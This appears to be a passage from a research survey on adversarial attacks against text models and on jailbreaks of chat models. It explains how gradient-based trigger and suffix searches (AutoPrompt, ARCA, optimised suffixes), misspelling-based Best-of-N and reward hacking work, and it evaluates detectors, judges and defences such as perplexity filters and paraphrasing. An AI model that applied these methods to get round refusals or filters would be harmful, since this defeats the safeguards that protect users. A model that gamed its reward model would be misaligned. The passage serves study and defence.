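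Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on examples that TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and Morris and colleagues' tightened attack made to fool BERT on three datasets. With its threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered texts, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of the altered ones. A detector that flags high perplexity under GPT-2 caught between 13.9% and 69.5%. WDR, which deletes each word in turn and measures the classifier's response, came close to RTD-Guard's accuracy but took 384 seconds to process 2,444 texts, while RTD-Guard took 35 seconds.

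If one text in 1,000 were an attack, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean about 100 false alarms for every attack caught.

None of the attacks tested took the detector into account. The discriminator is public, so an informed attacker could run it during the search and reject any replacement that it ranks as suspicious. The attacker could also change more than five words, so that masking leaves some of the edits in place, or keep editing until the classifier assigns high confidence to the wrong label. DARCY's detection rate for universal triggers fell sharply once attackers could search against its detector, and RTD-Guard has not yet been tested against attacks of this kind.

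## What jailbreak research took from these attacks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might decline to write a scam email until a user finds wording that works.

Some jailbreaks come from programs that search for damaging tokens, and these programs descend from HotFlip and universal triggers. Many other jailbreaks have little to do with research on text classifiers. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe early users who "social engineered" ChatGPT by inventing a respectable reason for a harmful request. People found such stories by trial and error.

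### Prompts found with gradients

Wallace and colleagues' trigger search looked for tokens that make a model give a wrong answer. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a variant of it to find tokens that help a model answer correctly. Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh worked on both papers.

AutoPrompt tests what BERT and RoBERTa learned from filling in hidden words. A tester can do this by hand, putting "this movie was" and a blank after a review and checking whether the model gives "fantastic" or "terrible" the higher probability. But if the model does badly, the tester can't tell whether it never learned the task or the prompt was poorly worded, so AutoPrompt searches for better wording. It adds several trigger tokens and a blank to every review and chooses a set of words to stand for each label, such as "marvelous" for positive. It then runs the trigger search, keeping the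 tokens that make the correct labels most probable.

The probability of a label $y$ is the total probability of the words $V_y$ that stand for it:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

If the model gives two positive words probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, the positive label gets a total of 0.05. The prediction is positive if the probabilities of the negative words add up to less than 0.05.

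On film reviews, RoBERTa scored 85.2% with a handwritten prompt and 91.4% with AutoPrompt's wording, while BERT's score rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. In a test of factual knowledge, BERT's first answer was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's wording, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. The best wording for RoBERTa on reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which is as meaningless to people as Wallace and colleagues' triggers.

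### Searching for a prompt and its output together

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, applied this kind of search to auditing, which means looking for a model's failures before its release. An auditor might want to find a French prompt that the model continues in English, without knowing either the prompt or the continuation in advance. Their algorithm, ARCA, changes the prompt $x$ and the output $o$ one token at a time to maximise

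$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

Here $\phi$ scores how well the pair matches the behaviour the auditor is looking for, and $\lambda$ weights the other term, which favours outputs the model is likely to produce. If the model gives the whole output a probability above 0.5, each token in it must also have a probability above 0.5, so the model will produce that output if it always picks the most likely next token.

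Like the trigger search, ARCA ranks replacements with a gradient estimate and runs the model on the best few. But the gradient at an output token measures only how that token affects later ones, so it is zero for the last token. It doesn't include how likely the model was to choose the token, so ARCA gets that probability directly from the model. ARCA also averages gradients taken at several random tokens, because an estimate made at the current token is less accurate for distant replacements.

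One test measured how often each method found a prompt that made GPT-2 produce a particular three-token toxic comment. Among the comments for which at least one run of any method succeeded, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. Across all the comments, every method succeeded less than half the time. GBDA had cut BERT's accuracy on several classification datasets to below 5%, so getting a model to write a specific phrase seems to be much harder than changing a classifier's label.

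Some of the prompts transferred to GPT-3. When Jones and colleagues gave it 100 of GPT-2's prompts, it produced the same first token for half of them and toxic text for a fifth.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published optimised suffixes that make chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Their method builds on AutoPrompt and combines gradients with random search to find the suffixes, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues explain in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023).

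Two methods can make similar edits without one being derived from the other. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) groups the suffix search with HotFlip, TextFooler and BERT-Attack because all four choose among token replacements. But TextFooler and BERT-Attack, unlike the suffix search, don't use gradients, so the suffix search was not derived from them. Best-of-N, a jailbreak method described in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), collects many responses to randomly misspelled copies of a request. Belinkov and Bisk had already used random misspellings, but the idea is too simple for the similarity to show that Best-of-N came from their work.

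### Why a failed attack proved little

Before the optimised suffixes appeared, automated text attacks on chat models had mostly failed. Carlini and colleagues asked whether this meant the models were robust. They used two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, to insert at most 30 tokens into a conversation and make a model produce a toxic phrase. When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a chat version of LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid toxic output. GBDA never succeeded more than 16% of the time.

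Vicuna's training might have made it robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to find inputs that worked. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers built problems that they knew had solutions:

1. Take a short piece of ordinary text and put many different token sequences in front of it, recording how the model continues each one.
2. Choose a continuation that occurs very rarely.
3. Ask the attack to find any sequence that produces this continuation.

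For example, a model nearly always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but certain text before "Barack" could make the model add a closing bracket instead. The exhaustive search has already found such text, so if the attack fails, the failure is due to a weakness in the attack.

On GPT-2, ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. When the attacks could change ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. These results show that both attacks can fail on a model that still has weaknesses. They don't estimate how many jailbreaks the attacks missed, because the continuations were harmless and had a probability of about one in a million.

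Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images. Gradients work much better on images than on text, and the attack produced the chosen toxic text every time. They predicted that a better text attack would also succeed. Within months, Jain and colleagues measured a 79% success rate for Zou and colleagues' suffixes against Vicuna. The prediction was correct, although 8% and 79% are not directly comparable because the two studies used different goals and tests.

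### Judging a response instead of a label

An attack on a sentiment classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label, for example from "positive" to "negative". A jailbreak has to change a whole response, and a model can comply in many different words. Jailbreak searches therefore usually target a short opening to the response that makes compliance likely. A person or an automated method must then judge whether the full response complies.

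The attacker also no longer has to keep the input natural. Jain and colleagues argue that people seldom check what users send to a chatbot, so there is little value in disguising the attack. They suggest limiting the attacker's computation instead. The suffix search they tested used 513,000 model evaluations across two models, and they estimate that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image models. However, someone who hides instructions in an email for another person's AI assistant may still need the email to look ordinary.

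Validity still matters, but it now depends on the response. A model that answers a rewritten request with harmless advice has not failed, even if it does not refuse. Checking this requires comparing the response with the original request, and many studies use another language model, called a judge, to do so.

### When the judge is wrong

Evaluations of synonym attacks could wrongly count an attack as successful when a similarity model missed a change in meaning. Jailbreak evaluations can similarly count a failed attack as successful when a judge mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one.

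In early work, Jones and colleagues stopped using neural toxicity classifiers in ARCA's objective because the search found text that fooled the classifiers but wasn't toxic. Carlini and colleagues instead counted a response as toxic if it contained a listed word. In a few cases, the model used a listed word and then said it was joking or that the word was inappropriate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured the problem on a larger scale. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people rated 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. The raters saw the original request and scored each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the response's instructions wouldn't work, because the ratings measured willingness to comply.

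People considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%. The paper prints 78% beside this count and 22% beside the 5,205 harmless responses, but the percentages appear to be swapped. It also reports that the number of responses fell as the harm rating rose, which supports the lower figure.

Four other judges then assessed a sample containing equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. They did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Taking a vote would not have helped much, because the judges made many of the same mistakes. The accuracy of three judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on responses that all the other judges had misjudged.

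The sample excluded everything StrongREJECT had considered safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so these results don't show that judges are near chance on all responses. But flagged responses count as successes, so wrongly flagged ones inflate the attack success rate.

The paper corrects for this in the same way as for invalid synonym attacks. It multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

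A judge's mistakes are especially likely to inflate the measured success rate of Best-of-N, because it can sample thousands of responses to one request, and a single harmless response that the judge wrongly flags counts as a success.

The correction can also be too large. If an attack produces five flagged responses to one request and each has an independent 25% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The correction also cannot add back harmful responses that the judge missed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

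Other studies also differ on how much judge error matters. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, found especially low agreement between people and a GPT judge on responses from two of five models. Llama Guard, another judge, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. For those same two models, the success rates from two newer judges differed by about 30%.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports a smaller effect for jailbreaks that use images. One person labelled 250 responses, many of them close to the judge's threshold, and agreed with the judge on 80% of them (kappa 0.594). Using the human labels would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points, too little to alter any of the study's conclusions. A judge can therefore make many mistakes and still rank attacks correctly, as long as its mistakes do not favour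 one of them.

### Defences borrowed from classifiers and image models

Jain and colleagues tested several older kinds of defence against the optimised suffixes. They drew the categories mainly from image research, where attackers who knew about a defence had repeatedly found ways around it.

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model considers very unlikely, so it works well against suffixes made of unrelated tokens. But a long, fluent request can hide a short suffix. If 40 ordinary tokens have an average negative log probability of 3 and ten suffix tokens average 10, the whole prompt averages 4.4, which might pass. A filter that examines ten tokens at a time would also measure the suffix's average of 10.

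Both kinds of filter caught almost every suffix, but they also rejected 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues then changed the attack so that it also searched for more likely text. The new suffixes usually got past the whole-prompt filter, but at most 32% passed the windowed filter. When the search gave more weight to likelihood, the attack became no more effective than making the harmful request without a suffix.

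That result reflects the search methods available in 2023. Later attacks produce more natural text. *LinkPrompt* (2024) reports that, in most cases, a perplexity filter weakened its triggers for prompt-based classifiers less than it weakened those of an earlier method. *MemPoison* (2026), which attacks the stored memories of AI agents, found that strict filtering was less effective against its natural-looking entries unless the filtering also harmed normal use. A perplexity filter is also unlikely to catch a fluent story written by a person.

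In paraphrasing, another model rewrites the prompt, which should preserve the request but disrupt an attack that depends on exact tokens. A related method, retokenisation, randomly splits words into smaller pieces, so the model receives the same text as different tokens. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Input | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 5% | 31% |
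| With optimised suffix | 79% | 96% |
| With suffix, after paraphrasing | 5% | 33% |
| With suffix, after retokenisation | 52% | 52% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect, but it lowered the quality of the models' answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%. An attacker who has the paraphraser's parameters can also attack the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues found an input that made a paraphraser reproduce a chosen adversarial text exactly. They expect such an attack to be harder if the paraphraser is secret.

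Retokenisation was less effective and slightly weakened the models' own refusals. It raised the share of requests without a suffix that Vicuna complied with from 6% to 11%. An attack designed to work despite the splitting did no better than the original suffixes.

Smoothing over character noise works like SAFER, but it takes the vote over randomly misspelled copies of a prompt instead of copies with random synonyms. If a suffix still works on 30% of the copies, a majority vote over five independent copies would let it succeed about 16% of the time, but the model would have to run five times. Best-of-N uses the same kind of noise to attack, trying many misspelled copies to find one that the model doesn't refuse. Smoothing therefore works only if the model still refuses most copies of a harmful request.

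Adversarial training was the hardest defence to transfer to large language models. HotFlip could make new examples for every training batch, but a single optimised suffix could take hours to find. Jain and colleagues instead trained on harmful requests written by people, and optimised suffixes still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. Reading models trained on distractors in one position had similarly been fooled by distractors in another. Tamber and colleagues cite later work that trained chat models on optimised suffixes or, like FreeLB, on slightly shifted embeddings. Training on shifted embeddings often improved resistance to several kinds of attack but made the models somewhat less useful.

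Jain and colleagues' results are mostly early evidence that simple defences make attacks harder. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey from the following year, still called for designing attacks around each defence and measuring how much the defences reduce performance.

### Attacks on models that score text

Tamber and colleagues avoid judging open-ended responses by studying models that output a score. A retriever finds passages relevant to a query, a reranker puts them in order, and a reward model rates a language model's answers. The researchers treat all three as text scorers. An attack succeeds if, for instance, an edited irrelevant passage outranks every relevant one. This test is almost as clear as checking whether a classifier's label changed, although it assumes that the edits do not make the passage relevant.

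The attacks include random typos, HotFlip's token swaps, and replacements suggested by a masked language model. Others insert an unrelated sentence or the query itself. Tamber and colleagues trained scorers on several of these changes and tested whether protection against one carried over to another. These are some of their results for rerankers, with failed attacks counted as 512 edits in the average:

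| Training | HotFlip attack succeeds | Average edits | Inserted sentence raises score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% |
| On HotFlip swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% |
| On inserted text | 100% | 52 | 0.2% |
| Four methods combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% |

Training the reranker on HotFlip swaps nearly tripled the number of edits an attacker needed but did not protect it against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but left the model slightly more vulnerable to swaps. The combined method protected against both, and the reranker's average performance on ordinary searches rose from 61.5 to 62.4.

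The success rates are high partly because the attacker could make up to 512 edits and test 256 candidates at each step. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller limits made the models look much more robust than they were, so they also compared the number of edits needed.

Developers use scores from reward models to train chatbots, and a chatbot can learn to produce text that scores well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it amounts to an unintended attack on the reward model. Tamber and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models. In direct comparisons, the chatbots with adversarially trained reward models won about 46% of the time and lost 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. They also drifted less from the original model during training. The advantage is modest, and another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the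 winners.
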